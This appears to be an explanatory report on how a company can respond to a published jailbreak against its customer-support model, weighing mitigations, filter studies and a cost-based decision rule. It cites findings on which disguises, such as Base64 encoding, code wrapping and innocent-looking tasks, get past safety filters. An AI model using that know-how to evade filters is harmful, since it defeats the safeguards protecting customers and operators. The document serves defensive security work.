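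Nims's argument assumes that a fix exists. Installing vLLM 0.14.1 removes a known flaw, and the team can reverse the update if it breaks something. But there is no corrected version of Fennel-7B to install against a jailbreak. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) explain that retraining a large model is so slow and expensive that its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks.

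Retraining may also leave much of the weakness in place, as it did when Tan and colleagues added refusals to the fine-tuning data, and it can do damage. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes "catastrophic forgetting", in which training a filter on a new threat makes it worse at recognising old ones. A retrained assistant could similarly get worse at answering customers.

Fixing a learned weakness often takes more work than investigating it, and neither may settle whether the system is exposed. The team can still use mitigations, which limit the harm or block the attack without removing the weakness.

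### Measures that need no diagnosis

CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* advises organisations without a fix to either mitigate the flaw, for example by shutting down services or adding security controls, or accept the risk. A team can take any of the following measures before it knows whether the attack works.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
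| Remove the model's tools | Refunds, messages or record searches that an attacker triggers | Staff do this work by hand | The model can still write harmful text |
| Isolate the service | An intruder moving to other machines or sending data out | Features that need those connections | Data on the server itself stays at risk |
| Restrict users | Attacks by strangers | Some customers lose access | A permitted user can still attack, or paste in hostile text |
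| Add a filter | Attacks that resemble known ones | Some harmless messages get blocked | Attackers reword the attack |
| Return to an earlier version | Weaknesses that a recent change introduced | Recent improvements | The old version may have older flaws |
| Suspend the service | Every new attack through it | The whole service | Earlier theft or damage remains |

Removing the model's tools often gives the most protection for the effort, because it works the same way against a jailbreak, a prompt injection or a backdoor. The team only needs to know what the model could do if someone controlled it, not how the attack works.

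Returning to an earlier version helps in fewer cases. If an attacker had planted messages in the conversations that Ostrey used for its latest fine-tuning, the previous weights would be safer. But if the weakness comes from Fennel-7B, every version of the assistant may have it. CERT/CC also warns that going back to old software can reintroduce flaws that a team has already fixed.

Mitigations can also stop working. A firewall rule protects a system only until someone changes it, so the team should write down who is responsible for each measure and when to review it. The team should also check its logs, because an attacker may have got in before the mitigation was in place.

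### How well do quick filters work?

A ready-made filter may do little against a new jailbreak, although filters are an obvious response because a team can change them without touching the model. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested LlamaGuard, a widely used filter, on 100 harmful requests in plain language, and it blocked 72%. When they disguised the same requests, it blocked 50% of those wrapped in a template of instructions, 20% of those hidden in program code and 12% of those encoded in Base64, which represents text as a string of letters and digits.

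Results also vary widely between attacks. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one filter cut the success rates of two kinds of jailbreak from 74–93% to zero on both models tested. A third kind, which hides the request inside an innocent-looking task, succeeded in 60–63% of attempts without the filter and 63–67% with it. Ostrey's team should therefore test any new filter against the published jailbreak before relying on that filter.

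Training a filter on examples of a new attack makes it much more effective. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started with one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods, had a language model write about 1,000 variations on each, and trained a filter on them. Averaged over three protected models, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same methods and more than 15 for altered versions. Without the variations, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% for the full set.

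The researchers also had a language model write text patterns that block matching messages, which a small team could do in an afternoon. The patterns worked well against the original attacks but noticeably worse than the trained filter against altered ones. The altered versions were fixed in advance, so the experiment didn't test attackers who adapt to the new filter. Peng and colleagues don't consider rapid response enough on its own when a single harmful reply could cause great damage.

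Piet and colleagues tested how quickly a filter goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from 2023. A filter trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week on its own past decisions, it missed 0.3% overall and wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless messages. This works only if attacks change gradually, because a filter that mistakes a new kind of attack for a harmless message will then be trained to treat it as harmless. The study also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the filter.

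The best evidence from a working product comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a filter sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor, where some of the researchers work. Once staff had found a new threat and collected at least 30 examples, AI agents wrote the training data and retrained the filter. This took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats.

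An update can reduce false alarms as well as missed attacks. Sangfor's old filter caught 97% of a new kind of role-play jailbreak but blocked 67% of harmless role-play messages. After the update, it caught 98% of the jailbreaks and blocked 2% of the harmless messages. The system failed to handle one threat, an attack in languages with little training data. It also checks only single messages or exchanges, so it could miss an attack that develops over a long conversation.

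Ming and colleagues compared their system with Yang and colleagues' adaptive filter, which updates itself when a message looks unusual. The filter never adapted to two of six new threats because the harmful messages looked ordinary. Someone still has to notice the attack, and an announcement alerts Ostrey to it.

### A rule for deciding

A mitigation is worth its cost if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger:

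p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

The team should act before it knows whether the system is exposed if p exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of the mitigation, L is the loss from a successful attack, and p is the chance of a successful attack that the mitigation would prevent while it is in place. If the mitigation costs $20,000 and a successful attack would cost $500,000, the threshold is 4%.

To estimate p, the team can multiply three chances: that its system is exposed, that someone would then attack it successfully during the period, and that the mitigation would stop that attack. The attack's published success rate is not an estimate of p. Suppose the three chances are 50%, 20% and 80%. Then p is 8%, and the team should act even though there is only a 50% chance that its system is exposed. If the mitigation is a filter that would stop only 30% of such attacks, p is 3% and the team should look for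 a better mitigation.

Suppose the team can first run a reliable test that takes two days and costs $3,000, and the chance of exposure is still 50%. Testing first costs $13,000 on average: $3,000 for the test plus half of the $20,000 for the mitigation, which the team pays for only if the system is exposed. That saves $7,000 compared with acting at once, but it leaves the system unprotected for two days. If q is the chance that an exposed system suffers a preventable attack in those two days, the expected loss from waiting is 50% × q × $500,000. This exceeds $7,000 when q is above 2.8%, and acting at once is then better.

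Many mitigations cost money only while they are in place. In those cases, the team can switch off a tool today, run the test, and switch the tool back on if the result justifies it.

The inputs to the rule are guesses, so the team should try a low and a high estimate. If both are above the threshold, more precision won't change the decision. L should include harm to customers, and C should include harmless messages that a filter blocks. A company that one large loss would bankrupt should act even below the calculated threshold, because the rule treats a small chance of ruin like any other average loss.

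### How the rule relates to SSVC

CERT/CC's Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses decision trees in place of probabilities. Its tree for organisations that run software has four inputs:

- **Exploitation:** none, a public proof of concept, or active attacks
- **System exposure:** small, controlled or open
- **Automatable:** whether attackers can reliably automate the attack
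- **Human impact:** low to very high, combining safety with the organisation's ability to do its work

Each combination leads to one of four priorities: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle (sooner than usual, with overtime if necessary) and immediate. Only three of the 72 combinations lead to "immediate", and all three require active attacks on an open system.

A jailbreak with a published prompt counts as having a public proof of concept from the first day. Ostrey's assistant is open to the internet and attackers can automate their messages, so the tree gives "scheduled" if the impact is low or medium. Credible reports of real attacks would raise the priority to "out-of-cycle".

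The tree's inputs on exploitation, exposure and automation roughly correspond to p, and human impact to L, but it has no input for C. The omission matters little for software updates, which often cost similar amounts, but removing a tool may cost a hundredth as much as suspending a service. Ostrey could use the tree to decide which problem to handle first and the rule to choose the measure.

The tree has no "unknown" option either. CERT/CC's *Likely Decision Points and Relevant Data* recommends making a reasonable assumption, based on past events, that others can see and challenge. Ostrey's estimate of a 50% chance of exposure should also be based on past events and open to challenge. CERT/CC leaves an organisation's tolerance for risk to future work.

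CISA's June directive applies a similar tree to US federal agencies. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists its four yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, whether the public can reach the system, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives them total control. The answers determine whether the flaw must be fixed within 3, 14 or 60 days or at the next major upgrade. Some of the three-day cases also require a check for signs of a break-in. According to Garrity of VulnCheck, agencies have 180 days from the directive's issue to meet these deadlines, so they have until 7 December 2026.

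The directive sets a three-day deadline for a flaw that gives outsiders total control of a public server through an automated attack, even if nobody has reported an attack. This combines Hansen and Carney's ranking with some of Nims's urgency. The directive suits jailbreaks less well because CISA's list contains only flaws with CVE numbers, so it would leave out most jailbreaks, however often attackers used them.

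### Ostrey on the day of the announcement

Suppose researchers publish the jailbreak against Fennel-7B on a Monday morning.

| System | Known | Unknown | Done first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | It is built on Fennel-7B, anyone can send it messages, and it can start refunds | Whether the jailbreak works after Ostrey's training and through its filter | Switch off the refund tool, block the published prompts, then test a copy |
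| Image classifier | It doesn't read text | Nothing that affects the decision | Nothing |
| Writing tool | Only employees use it, and it can only return text to them | Which base model it uses, and whether the supplier has responded | Ask the supplier, and remind staff to check drafts made from outside text |

The team can justify switching off the refund tool with rough numbers. Handling refunds by hand costs about $400 a day, and an attacker might obtain $30,000 in improper refunds before anyone noticed. Switching the tool off is therefore worthwhile if p, the daily chance of such an attack, is above about 1.3%. If there is a 50% chance that the tool is exposed and a 5% chance that someone would exploit an exposed tool on a given day, p is 2.5%, so the team should switch it off.

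Suspending the whole assistant would cost perhaps $6,000 a day. With refunds already off, the remaining danger is harmful or false text, which the team estimates would cost $40,000 per incident. The threshold for suspension is therefore a 15% daily chance of an incident, well above 2.5%. The team should count only the extra loss that suspension would prevent, since including the refunds again would overstate its benefit.

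By Wednesday the team may have several hundred failed attempts at the jailbreak, which is weak evidence that the assistant is safe. Before switching the refund tool back on, the team could add ordinary code that checks each request against the order records and Ostrey's refund policy. A successful jailbreak could still produce a bad reply, but it couldn't trigger a refund that the policy forbids.
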